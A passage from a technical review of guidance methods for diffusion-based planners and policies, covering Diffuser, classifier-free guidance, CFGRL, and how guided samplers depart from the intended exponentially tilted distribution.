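Janner and colleagues tested both ways of setting a target. In the table, a score of 100 means matching a reference expert on the maze and robot tasks, and perfect execution on the block tasks.

| Task | How the target entered | Diffuser | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, same goal every time | Fixed start and goal | 119.5 | 47.0 (IQL) |
| Maze, new goal each episode | Fixed start and goal | 129.4 | 21.5 (MPPI) |
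| Blocks, tallest tower | No guidance | 58.7 | 24.4 (conservative Q-learning) |
| Blocks, specified order | Guidance | 45.6 | 0.0 |
| Blocks, rearrangement | Guidance | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Walking robots, nine datasets | Return gradient | 77.5 | 78.9 (Trajectory Transformer) |

MPPI is a conventional optimizer that tries random variations of a plan, and in the mazes it had access to the true dynamics. Its low score shows that these mazes are hard even without prediction errors.

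Diffuser's largest margins came in the mazes, where it used no reward gradient. On the walking robots, where the return gradient guided planning, Diffuser was about level with conservative Q-learning (77.6) and IQL (77.0), somewhat ahead of the Decision Transformer (74.7) and far ahead of plain imitation (51.9). The gain over imitation varied widely. On Hopper with medium-replay data, Diffuser scored 93.6 and imitation 18.1, but on HalfCheetah with medium data the scores were 42.8 and 42.6. The comparison does not include Diffuser without guidance, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gradient. On the exceptional dataset with w = 0.0001, Diffuser scored 103.3 and imitation 52.5, which suggests that other parts of the method matter too.

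The three block tasks tested whether a single diffusion model, trained on 10,000 demonstrations, could serve new objectives. To stack blocks in a specified order, Janner and colleagues added two guides, one that favored plans ending in the desired stack and one that favored contact between the robot arm and the right block. The maze model also switched from one goal to random goals without retraining, and its score did not drop, while IQL's fell from 47.0 to 16.9 even after retraining with goals as an input. This is good evidence that a user can change the target of a fixed planner. However, the new targets were close to the data, since the maze recordings already contained trips between randomly chosen places.

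Later planners have kept this flexibility. *RS-Diffuser*, from June 2026, produces cautious, neutral or risk-seeking plans from one trained model by changing the gradient at run time. But guidance is no longer the usual way to improve a diffusion planner. According to An and Zhou, recent planners mostly use value estimates to rank complete plans, if they use them at all. Many also generate only states and leave the actions to a second model, which tends to pick the most common action in the data for a given transition, even if another has a higher value.

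### Does sampling avoid adversarial plans?

Janner and colleagues developed Diffuser partly because strong optimizers tend to exploit errors in learned models. When they used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside optimizers such as MPPI, the results were no better than random actions. They concluded that Diffuser works because it combines modeling and planning, not because its predictions are more accurate.

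The test supports that conclusion, but it does not show that adversarial plans caused the failure. A network trained to denoise whole plans may be a poor simulator for an optimizer that proposes unusual actions. The test also does not address J, the other learned function. Diffuser still follows the gradient of J upward, while the denoising network moves the plan back toward the data. This makes physically absurd plans less likely, but it does not guard against plausible plans whose return J overestimates.

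A classifier can also predict well and still have inaccurate gradients. Adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000x) to its log-probability changes the probability by about 1% at most but changes the slope of the log-probability by up to 10. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) uses such ripples to construct classifiers whose predictions become almost perfect while the error in their gradients grows without limit.

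They also prove a guarantee for sufficiently smooth classifiers. If K is the average KL divergence between the true and predicted class probabilities, and d is the number of dimensions, the mean squared error of the gradient is at most about d·√K, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. K has to fall by a factor of 100 to reduce the bound by a factor of 10. The bound is also larger for long plans with many state variables, because they have a large d.

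In Dhariwal and Nichol's image experiments with w = 1 and an unconditional model, the classifier gave the final images a probability of about 50% of belonging to the requested class, but the images did not look like that class. This would be expected if the gradients had changed features that affect the classifier's output but not what a person sees. However, a larger weight produced recognizable images, and Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the weight tenfold without getting adversarial examples.

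Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, trained the guidance classifier to resist adversarial changes as well as noise. This lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 2.97 to 2.85. Human raters also clearly preferred the new images, which matters more because FID relies on an image classifier that guidance might partly fool.

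### Overconfident guides

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right: of the images it labels with 80% confidence, 80% should have that label. Guidance depends on this because the push fades as confidence rises. With two classes, let f be the difference between the classifier's raw outputs for them. Then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and

∇ log p = (1 − p) · ∇f

At p = 0.5 the guidance term is half of ∇f, and at p = 0.99 it is a hundredth. The small value is correct if the image really has a 99% chance of belonging to the class. But if the classifier reaches 99% confidence while the image is only partly denoised, the remaining steps get almost no guidance.

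Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, observed this problem during sampling, where the most confident quarter of their samples stayed at nearly full confidence through most of the process. They fine-tuned a classifier with an extra loss that penalizes the gap between its confidence and whether it was right, which improved FID from 6.15 to 5.94. The gain is small, and better calibration may not be the whole explanation. For each image, the loss is √((confidence − correctness)² + β), where correctness is 1 or 0. If β is very small, a classifier that is right 80% of the time minimizes this loss with 100% confidence. Only with a larger β does the loss behave like squared error, which is lowest at 80% confidence.

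Their other remedy keeps the classifier unchanged and adds a guidance term that discourages premature certainty. With the stronger of two standard classifiers, this lowered FID from 2.19 to 2.13. These figures come from 50,000 images and the previous pair from 10,000, so the two remedies' results are not directly comparable.

Diffuser's return predictor has a different weakness. It outputs a return rather than a probability, so its push does not automatically fade as the prediction rises. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, show that its gradient is wrong even if it predicts the average return perfectly. Suppose a noisy plan will turn into one with a return of 10 with probability u, and one with a return of 0 otherwise. The predictor learns the average, 10u, which has a constant slope of 10 in u. The exact tilt requires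 log(1 − u + u·e¹⁰), whose slope is about 1/u, or 100 at u = 0.01 and 2 at u = 0.5. The predictor therefore pushes too weakly while the good plan is unlikely and too strongly once u exceeds about 0.1.

Lee and Choi prove that for some noisy plans this error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of entries in the plan, and they blame it for infeasible plans. Their method finds the recorded trajectories closest to the current plan and, after each guidance step, projects the plan onto the main directions in which those trajectories vary. This also limits how much a plan can differ from the recorded trajectories.

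Lee, Kim and Choi had instead trained a network to predict how much a plan would change if it were noised and then restored, and used the network's gradient to steer away from infeasible plans. They found that errors in the network could push a plan in a bad direction, so they added a further penalty to keep the sampler from exploiting those errors.

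## Guidance without a separate classifier

A diffusion model can also guide its own sampling toward a target. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) objected to classifier guidance on two grounds. It requires training an extra classifier on noisy images. Its sampler also follows the classifier's gradient, as an adversarial attack does, so it might score well on classifier-based quality measures simply by fooling those classifiers. Their classifier-free guidance instead uses the difference between two predictions of the same network.

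### Two predictions from one network

During training, the network receives a noisy example x and its label c, but 10% or 20% of the time the developer replaces the label with an empty one, ∅. The network therefore learns to predict the noise both with and without the condition. At each sampling step, the sampler uses

ε(x, ∅) + w · (ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅))

where ε is the predicted noise. With w = 0 this is the prior, and with w = 1 it is plain conditioning. (Ho and Salimans count the weight from the conditional model, so their w is one lower.)

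The predicted noise is proportional to the gradient of the log density, so the difference in brackets is proportional to ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x). Bayes' rule, applied as in classifier guidance, reduces this expression to ∇ log p(c | x), the gradient a classifier would supply. The two predictions therefore define an implicit classifier, and guidance is meant to sample from a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ.

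With w above 1, the sampler extrapolates. If the network predicts 2 for some entry without the condition and 3 with it, w = 1.5 gives 3.5, which is beyond both predictions. At the junction described earlier, where going right is rarer in the data but succeeds more often, conditioning on success sends the planner right only 36% of the time, the same share as among the successful episodes. The formula gives 74% for w = 2 and 93% for w = 3, so the planner goes right much more often than the successful episodes did.

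All this assumes exact predictions, but the difference between two outputs of a real network need not be the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans consider this an advantage, because the sampler then isn't following a classifier's gradient, but it also means that the result the formula describes isn't guaranteed. On ImageNet images 128 pixels wide, raising w from 1 to 1.3 lowered FID from 7.27 to 2.43, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance. However, each step requires two passes through the network, and halving the number of steps to compensate gave a best FID of 3.02.

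### Decision Diffuser

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) applied classifier-free guidance to planning. Its planner, Decision Diffuser, learns from trajectories labeled with one of three things: the return, scaled to between 0 and 1; a constraint, such as one block being above another; or a skill, such as a particular gait. To get a high return, the user requests a return of 1. The guidance weight was between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the task.

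Unlike Diffuser, it generates only states, because some actions, such as motor torques, change abruptly and are hard to generate by diffusion. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, takes the current state and the next planned one and outputs the action that leads from the first to the second. In a block-pushing task, a version that also generated actions did about as well when the actions were smooth changes of position (87% success against 88%), but worse when they were torques (72% against 85%).

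Decision Diffuser also uses low-temperature sampling, which reduces the random noise added at each denoising step to favor more typical plans. On one Hopper dataset, halving the variance of this noise gave a normalized return of 111.8, compared with 107.1 for full noise and 104.3 for no noise.

In 2022, Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 over the nine walking-robot datasets, about three points ahead of the Trajectory Transformer, the best earlier method. In a simulated kitchen it averaged 61, against 51 for conservative Q-learning. But classifier-free guidance may not explain most of the improvement. On the three Hopper datasets, replacing Diffuser's reward gradient with classifier-free guidance lowered the average from 87.6 to 84.7, and generating only states then raised it to 97.0.

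When conditioned on constraint labels, Decision Diffuser stacked blocks correctly 58% of the time, compared with 46% for Diffuser. When it was conditioned on gait labels, a separate classifier used for evaluation recognized the requested gait in about 98% of time steps for both bounding and pacing. Like other return-conditioned models, the planner was weak in unpredictable environments. When Ajay and colleagues replaced 10% of the actions in the block-pushing task with random ones, it no longer outperformed Diffuser or conservative Q-learning.

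### What the developer must know before training

Classifier or reward guidance lets the developer choose the target after training the generator. *CODA* (2026) notes that any differentiable scoring model can replace the classifier, including a value function or the likelihood of the plan's actions under a given policy.

A classifier-free planner can use only the kinds of labels it had in training. Ajay and colleagues tried to request a mixture of two gaits by adding their codes together, and the network failed to produce any gait, because it had never seen such a code. (Combining its separate predictions for the two gaits did work.)

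How restrictive this is depends on the label. Any state that a recorded episode later reached can serve as a goal label, so the developer need not foresee which goals users will choose. Language labels are broader still. *ACG* (2025) describes guidance for robot policies that compares the prediction for an instruction with the prediction for an empty text. A return label, however, is computed from a specific reward, so if the reward changes, the developer must relabel the trajectories and retrain.

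Ajay and colleagues argue that the two kinds of guidance are equivalent in theory but that classifier-free guidance works better in practice. A value function learned from fixed data can overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, and its gradient then steers the planner toward them. Return labels avoid that error, but a high return can still be due to luck, and a label computed from the delivery robot's scanner would still be too high for plan D.

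### Guidance as policy improvement

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, used guidance on policies that generate actions instead of whole plans. Their method, CFGRL, is based on a product policy:

π(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) · f(A(s, a))

Here π̂ is a reference policy, usually trained to imitate the data, and A is an action's advantage under π̂. The function f is nonnegative and nondecreasing in A, so the product policy's expected return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

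The proof starts with a single state. Draw two actions from π̂ independently, with values Q₁ and Q₂ and weights f₁ and f₂. The action with the higher value has at least as large a weight, so (f₁ − f₂)(Q₁ − Q₂) is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance of f and Q, so the covariance can't be negative either. Reweighting changes the average value in that state by

(average of Q under π) − V = covariance(f, Q) / (average of f)

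which is therefore at least zero. Russo's formula for conditioning on success is the case f = Q. The policy improvement theorem then extends the result to whole episodes. If taking one action from π and then going back to π̂ never lowers the expected return in any state, using π for every action doesn't lower it either.

If f meets the conditions, fʷ does too, so the guarantee holds for every w ≥ 0. With f = exp(A) and w = 1/β, the product policy is the exponential tilt that solves the KL-regularized problem, with advantages in place of returns.

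The theorem allows a larger weight to perform worse than a smaller one. Suppose a robot can take a sure 1 point or enter a room with two doors, worth 0 and 1.5 points. A reference policy that chooses at random averages 0.875 overall but only 0.75 in the room, so entering looks worse than taking the sure point. With f = exp(A) and w = 2, the robot enters the room 38% of the time, picks the better door 95% of the time once inside, and averages 1.16. With a very large w, it always takes the sure point and averages 1. *PrefPI* (2026), which learns from preferences between whole trajectories, has the stronger result that, under ideal conditions, expected utility never falls as w rises. Its weight applies to complete trajectories, so it can't favor a choice just because the reference policy would act badly after the alternative.

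### The CFGRL procedure and its results

CFGRL uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to data. This direction is a linear function of the gradient of the log density, so the same guidance formula applies. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a recorded state s and action a, some Gaussian noise a₀, and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Set the label o to 1 if the action's estimated advantage is at least zero, and to 0 otherwise. With a probability of 10%, replace it with ∅.
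3. Mix the noise and the action: aₜ = (1 − t) · a₀ + t · a.
4. Train the network v(aₜ, t, s, o) to predict a − a₀.

To act, the policy starts from noise and takes 16 small steps in the direction v(∅) + w · (v(o = 1) − v(∅)). The developer can change w without retraining.

Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with other ways of turning the same value estimates into a policy. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates recorded actions, weighting each by exp(A/β). DDPG and FQL train a policy to produce actions with a high estimated value while staying close to the data. The table gives average success rates in percent.

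| Benchmark | AWR | Diffusion AWR | DDPG | FQL | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, nine tasks | 21 | 28 | 2 | 27 | 37 |
| Robomimic, eight tasks | – | 46 | – | 38 | 56 |

CFGRL was best or tied for best on 13 of the 17 tasks. The results for single tasks are less reliable, since each comes from four training runs and the standard deviation was as high as 43 points. Frans and colleagues chose the best of five weights between 1 and 3 for each task. This requires trials in the environment, although the other methods also needed tuning, with retraining for each setting.

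For tasks with a goal state, CFGRL needs no value estimates. Imitating the actions that led to a goal g gives a product policy with w = 1, in which f is the discounted chance of reaching g after an action. Raising w to 3 increased the average success rate from 19% to 24% on 17 tasks, and from 10% to 17% on seven tasks with camera input. When one policy chose intermediate goals and another pursued them, guiding both raised the average from 28% to 41%. The theorem guarantees an improvement only over imitation without a goal (w = 0), so the gain over w = 1 was shown only by experiment.

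CFGRL's performance generally rises with the weight w, but on some tasks it declines beyond a weight that varies by task, probably because the policy moves too far from the data. All the tests were in simulation. The robot policy *π\*0.6* uses a similar yes-or-no advantage label on physical robots.

### Policies that do not denoise

Most reinforcement learning policies output a probability for each action directly and have no sampling steps to guide. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, adapted guidance to such policies by treating the observed state as the condition. Their network also learns a default distribution over actions, π(a | ∅), for when it does not see the state. The guided policy is

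π(a | s, w) ∝ π(a | ∅)¹⁻ʷ · π(a | s)ʷ

A weight above 1 exaggerates the effect of the state on the action. If the default torque is 0.1 and the ordinary policy applies 0.5 in this state, a weight of 1.5 gives 0.7.

The policy was trained with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. The gradient of the guided policy contains an extra term from the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. This term depends only on the state, and the average advantage under the guided policy is zero, so the term vanishes on average if the advantage estimates are accurate.

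Hiding the state in 10% of updates, as in classifier-free training, helped on two simple tasks with discrete actions but not on simulated robots. Qi and colleagues got better results by never hiding it and training with w = 1.1. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole for a maximum score of 500, ordinary PPO scored 271 after 100,000 steps. The guided policy scored 338 with w = 1 and 459 with w = 20. Part of this gain may come from less random behavior, since a large w makes a choice between two actions almost deterministic.

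On the robot tasks, returns began to fall at much lower guidance weights. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the return after a million steps rose from 2,296 at w = 1 to 3,509 at w = 1.2, then fell to 2,820 at 1.3 and 2,254 at 1.5. Ordinary PPO reached 3,056, and the margins of error are wide enough that the best guided policy may not be better than PPO.

Guidance can also combine two separate policies. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected experience with a mixture of a frozen exploring policy and a policy learning from rewards, then tested the learning policy alone. On a four-legged robot, this raised the return of one diffusion-based method from −24 to 1,425.

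### A weight that should not matter

In Qi and colleagues' discrete tasks, the policy computes the guided distribution directly, and changing w changes that distribution. In CFGRL's tests with value estimates, the label is yes or no, so f is 1 for actions with a non-negative advantage and 0 for the rest. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, so for every positive w the ideal policy is the reference policy restricted to actions with a non-negative advantage. Yet Frans and colleagues found that changing w could improve performance, as they acknowledge. The link to KL-regularized learning doesn't explain this mismatch, because it requires f = exp(A).

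A smoother label makes the ideal policy depend on the guidance weight. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy on recorded actions with weights σ(βA) and another with weights 1 − σ(βA), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Guidance pushes away from the second policy and toward the first. The ratio of the first weight to the second is exp(βA), so each extra unit of guidance shifts the policy further toward high-advantage actions. Liang and colleagues say that CFGRL lacks theoretical backing. This is too harsh, since CFGRL has an improvement theorem, but it is a fair criticism of how CFGRL uses the guidance weight.

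A numeric label brings a different problem. If the label y is the advantage plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², ordinary classifier-free guidance multiplies the reference policy by

exp(−w · (y − A)² / 2σ²)

Requesting an advantage of 2 then penalizes actions with advantages of 1 and 3 equally, and a larger w increases both penalties. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) instead computes the guidance term from the difference between the predictions for a high label y₊ and a low label y₋. The A² terms cancel, leaving the exponential tilt exp(w · (y₊ − y₋) · A / σ²).

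This works only if the network responds to the label. In a plain advantage-conditioned policy, moving the label from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the actions less than half as much as changing the initial noise did. Zhou and Levine got a stronger response by training the conditional part as a correction to an unconditional policy and by adding sampled actions with estimated advantages to the data. Their method outperformed CFGRL on 26 manipulation tasks. With the same trained network, their guidance performed about as well as ordinary guidance on 20 of these tasks and clearly better on the other six, where the data came from near-expert demonstrations.

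These methods avoid the puzzle in CFGRL but do not explain it. The ideal policy is the same for every positive w, so the effect of the weight must come from errors in the network or from the sampling itself. Ding and colleagues point out that the sampler need not end at the product distribution, even when the combined prediction is exact at every noise level.

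## Which distribution a guided sampler draws from

Guidance is meant to sample from the tilt p(x) · p(y | x)ʷ, where x is a finished plan and y is the condition. This is the exponential tilt with log p(y | x) as the reward and λ = w. Even if the reward is correct and the network's predictions are exact at every noise level, a guided sampler generally draws from a different distribution, because tilting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then tilting.

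### Averages of powers and powers of averages

Let xₜ be a plan that is still partly noise. To end at the tilt, a sampler has to pass through noisy versions of the tilt. Their density is proportional to

p(xₜ) · [average of p(y | x)ʷ]

where the average runs over the finished plans x that could lie behind xₜ. Guidance uses p(y | xₜ)ʷ instead. Since p(y | xₜ) is the average of p(y | x) over the same plans, guidance follows the gradient of

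p(xₜ) · [average of p(y | x)]ʷ

The two expressions are equal at w = 1. At higher weights, the average of the powers is larger than the power of the average unless all the possible finished plans fit the condition equally well. Guidance therefore gives too little weight to noisy plans that could still finish with either a good or a poor fit to the condition.

The junction from earlier shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the planner chooses the turn first and the later moves afterward, and every complete plan either certainly succeeds or certainly fails. Then p(success | plan) is 1 or 0, and raising it to a power changes nothing. Under the tilt over complete plans, the planner therefore goes right 36% of the time at every positive w, just as it does under plain conditioning. Guidance applied to the turn alone raises the average success rates, 0.5 for right and 0.1 for left, to the power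 w, so the planner goes right 93% of the time at w = 3. Failing to match the tilt does no harm here, and would help if some of the recorded successes were luck.

The same thing happens in masked discrete diffusion, where a model starts with every token hidden and reveals them one by one. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the guided process exactly for very short sequences. Guidance samples from the tilted distribution when the sequence has one token, but not when it has two, because the choice of the first token then depends on an average over the possible second tokens. At both lengths, guidance moves probability away from outputs that the requested class shares with other classes and toward outputs that only this class produces.

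### Samples at the edge of the class

In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the tilt can't explain any effect of the weight w. Two classes occupy separate regions, so every finished sample belongs to one class with certainty, and the tilt is the same for every positive w, as at the junction. Yet as w rises, the guided samples concentrate on the side of their region farthest from the other class. While a sample is noisy, its class is uncertain, and guidance pushes it away from the other class until the uncertainty is gone. For two intervals on a line, they prove that almost all samples end up near the outer end of their interval when w is large.

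They also prove a result for two overlapping classes, equally common and normally distributed with variance 1, one centered at −1 and the other at 1. When guidance targets the class at 1 with a large w, nearly every sample lands beyond √w. In this example, a sampler that adds no fresh noise follows the equation

dx/da = w − (w − 1) · tanh(a · x)

where a rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished sample. Solving it numerically for w = 10 gives a median of about 3.6. The median of the tilt is only about 1.8, and just one member of the class in 200 lies beyond 3.6.

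The assumption of exact predictions is also less realistic at high weights. In the example with separate intervals, the guided path swings past the edge of the data and then comes back. A network has seen few examples beyond that edge, so its predictions are least reliable where the path depends on them to return. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any average prediction error, however small, there are cases where a large enough w leaves the samples outside the data altogether. They suggest using the largest weight at which the path doesn't swing out and back.

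In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) find a similar drift in image models. They prove that if a class lies at the outer edge of a mixture, guidance moves each sample farther outward than plain conditioning would from the same starting noise. In images, this shows up as oversaturated color.

### The sampler matters too

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, worked out a case in which every distribution is a bell curve centered at zero. The prior has variance 2 and the conditional distribution has variance 1. They compared a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step with a deterministic one. Without guidance, the two produce the same distribution. With guidance, their variances differ from each other and from the tilt's:

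| Weight w | True tilt | Sampler with fresh noise | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

So a guidance weight doesn't specify a distribution on its own. A developer who switches to a deterministic sampler to save time also makes the plans less varied, even with the same network and the same w.

Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in the limit of small steps, each guided step of the sampler with fresh noise combines a denoising step toward the plain conditional distribution with a corrective step of Langevin dynamics, a method that samples from a distribution by following the gradient of its log density and adding noise. The proof only requires adding gradients. Let s and s_y be the gradients of the log densities of the prior and the conditional distribution. The denoising step contributes ½s_y, and a corrective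 step with weight v contributes ½(v · s_y + (1 − v) · s). Their sum equals the guided direction, w · s_y + (1 − w) · s, when v = 2w − 1. Guidance with w = 3 is therefore plain conditional sampling with a correction of weight 5.

Langevin dynamics reaches its target distribution only if it runs long enough, and here it takes one small step before the noise level changes. More corrective steps at each level, with the weight set to w, should bring the samples closer to the tilted distribution, but each extra step requires more passes through the network.

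### Mode collapse and its limits

Most of these examples treat the prior as a mixture and the condition as selecting one part of it. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that real networks often show the reverse, a crude unconditional prediction and a detailed conditional one. They model the prior as a single bell curve and the conditional distribution as several bell curves with equal spread, all equally far from the prior's center. For a planner, the conditional curves might represent distinct ways to earn a high return.

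In their exact solution, guidance first multiplies both each cluster's variance and its offset from the center by w. It then reweights the result toward the sample that the sampler produces when the starting noise is zero. The scaling exaggerates what is distinctive about each cluster, and the reweighting is mode collapse, the loss of variety as samples gather in one place.

The collapse has a limit. In n dimensions, the reweighting factor is at most w^(n/2), and the clusters' larger variance cancels it, so the density never exceeds the peak density of a single unguided cluster. Bradley and Nakkiran's example has no such limit, and its variance shrinks toward zero as w grows. The amount of variety lost to guidance therefore depends on both w and how the prior and conditional distributions differ. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large image models, where the collapse was limited,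 as their theory predicts.

### Learning a schedule that aims at the tilt

Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, keep ordinary guidance but let the weight vary with the noise level. They choose the schedule that brings the sampler's actual output q as close as possible to a tilt with exponent λ, as measured by D(q ‖ tilt). Up to a constant, this divergence is

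D(q ‖ prior) − λ · (average of log p(y | x) under q)

The first term penalizes moving away from the data, and the second rewards fitting the condition. The density of q is unknown, but Chen, Xu and Bu show how to estimate both terms from the way they change along the sampling path.

The learned schedules guide weakly while the sample is mostly noise and more strongly in parts of the middle range. This helped in one example where the prompt was for a photo of four cups. With a constant guidance weight of 9, the model turned a vague dark patch into a fifth cup early on, and later steps only sharpened it. With the learned schedule, the patch stayed vague and then disappeared.

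On ImageNet images 512 pixels wide, the best learned schedule had an FID of 1.45, compared with 1.83 for the best constant weight. An earlier hand-designed schedule, which applies guidance only over a chosen range of noise levels, reached 1.40. The timing of guidance matters, but aiming explicitly at the tilt hasn't yet produced a better FID than a good hand-designed schedule.

### The exact correction

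For a reward r, the guidance term that does lead to the tilt is the gradient of log h, where

h(xₜ) = average of exp(λ · r(x)) over all completions x of xₜ

This is the Doob h-function. With log p(y | x) as the reward and λ = w, it is the average of powers that ordinary guidance computes incorrectly. A sampler that follows ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log h(xₜ) draws from the exponentially tilted distribution, provided it adds enough fresh noise that the final sample does not depend on the starting noise.

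Computing h requires considering every way a half-finished plan could turn out, at every step. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual alternatives: learning the term in a compute-intensive training run, or replacing it with an average over a few samples, whose errors compound during sampling. The paper instead proposes a way to sample from a family of tilted distributions with one unconditionally trained model.

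Computing the sampled average slows generation. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) used FLUX.1, an image model with 12 billion parameters, and applied guidance at only five steps per image. An unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds. Guidance took 11 to 23 seconds with one completion per step and 37 to 76 seconds with eight. A general shortcut is unlikely, since recent work they cite proves that exact tilting is NP-hard (as hard as problems with no known efficient solution) even for some quadratic rewards.

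### What one completion does

With a single completion, the estimate of log h is λ · r(x). Over many small steps the randomness averages out, and the sampler follows λ times the gradient of the average reward. But log h is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ · r(x)), which is not λ times the average reward, so a bias remains however small the steps are. Diffuser's return predictor also learns an average, which causes the error that Lee and Choi found in its gradient.

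Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the bias for a Gaussian prior with variance σ² and a reward of −(x − a)², which is highest at the target a. The result depends on λσ²:

| λσ² | Shift of the mean toward the target: true tilt | One completion | Variance kept: true tilt | One completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 14% | 0.2% |

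One completion is good enough for a weak tilt, but with a stronger one the samples bunch together and overshoot the target. Suppose a robot's recorded speeds average 2 meters per second with a variance of 1, the target is 5, and λ is 1. The true tilt averages 4, a compromise between the target and the data. The one-completion estimate averages 5.2, which is above the target and further from the recorded speeds. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, because the samples gain reward by departing from the learned distribution more than the tilt allows. In this example, neither an error in the reward nor a complicated neural network causes it.

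Adding completions helps slowly, because with k completions the samples can differ from the one-completion result by at most a constant times √(log k). Doubling the limit at k = 8 takes 8⁴, or 4,096, completions. A related method that follows a single deterministic completion never overshoots, but it keeps only 0.2% of the variance when λ and σ² both equal 1.

Their remedy, reward damping, costs nothing extra. It replaces λ with

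λ / (1 + 2λ · v)

where v is the variance of the finished sample given the current noisy one. For the robot, guidance begins at a third of its full strength, when the speed is still undecided, and reaches full strength at the end. This recovers the tilt exactly if the prior is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and the reward is quadratic. A smaller constant λ can't do this. For other priors the formula is only an approximation, and the developer has to tune σ by trial. Its shape resembles the schedules that Chen, Xu and Bu learned, which also start weakly, although the two groups studied different kinds of guidance.

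### Choosing between distant modes

Damping does not fix a second failure. Suppose the prior consists of two well-separated clusters of equal size, such as plans that pass a building on the left and plans that pass it on the right. Every plan in the left cluster has a penalty of R, and the reward is otherwise flat. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove three results for this case:

- The true tilt picks the right cluster with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which is 99.3% for λR = 5.
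- Guidance with any finite number of completions picks it half the time, because the reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere.
- Best-of-n, which runs the guided sampler n times and keeps the sample with the highest reward, picks it with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

In a simulation, guidance picked the right cluster 50.2% of the time and best-of-8 picked it 99.6%. But best-of-n is not equivalent to the tilt, because its probability of picking the right cluster depends on n and not on λ or R. With a large n, it picks that cluster almost every time, even if the user wanted only a mild preference.

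A flat reward is an extreme case. When Dandapanthula and Boffi used a smooth one, guidance did shift samples toward the better cluster. But a noisy sample's completions mostly stay in the cluster it is already heading for, so a distant cluster has little influence even if its reward is very high. The exact h-function gives such a cluster exponentially more weight. On a checkerboard of 18 separate squares, with a reward centered at one point, the true tilted distribution had a total variance of 0.46. Guided samples had a variance of 1.93 with one completion and 1.40 with eight, because many remained in the wrong squares. Guided samples can therefore be too spread out across clusters even when they are too concentrated within a cluster.

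### Tests on images

Dandapanthula and Boffi used simple rewards with FLUX.1 that make over-optimization easy to see. For a picture of a welder, one reward was the brightness inside a circle minus the brightness outside it. Undamped guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder, while damped guidance kept the welder and still earned a high reward. When the reward was blueness, undamped guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, but damped guidance kept the fox orange and turned its sweater blue. Damping did at least as well as eight completions, with an eighth of the computation per guidance step. These comparisons are mainly illustrative because they used four images per condition and settings chosen separately for each prompt.

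They also measured whether a diner's neon sign clearly read "ECLIPSE", using the probability that a vision-language model assigned to "yes":

| Method | One image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| One completion | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Eight completions | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| One completion, damped | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Here undamped guidance lowered the reward it was meant to raise. Damped guidance scored higher than no guidance, but the difference is within the margin of error for 20 images. Selecting the best of 16 samples helped every method and left almost no difference between them. Whether an image has a readable sign seems to depend mostly on the starting noise, which guidance can't change.

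### The weight in CFGRL

The gap between guidance and the tilt may explain why Frans and colleagues found that changing w could improve CFGRL's performance, even though the ideal policy with a yes-or-no advantage label is the same for every positive w. The two labels correspond to the two separate classes in Chidambaram and colleagues' example. A finished action has either a non-negative or a negative advantage, but a noisy action could still become either kind, and a larger w pushes it farther from the border between them. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes the same behavior in classifier guidance, which moves samples away from the classifier's decision boundary.

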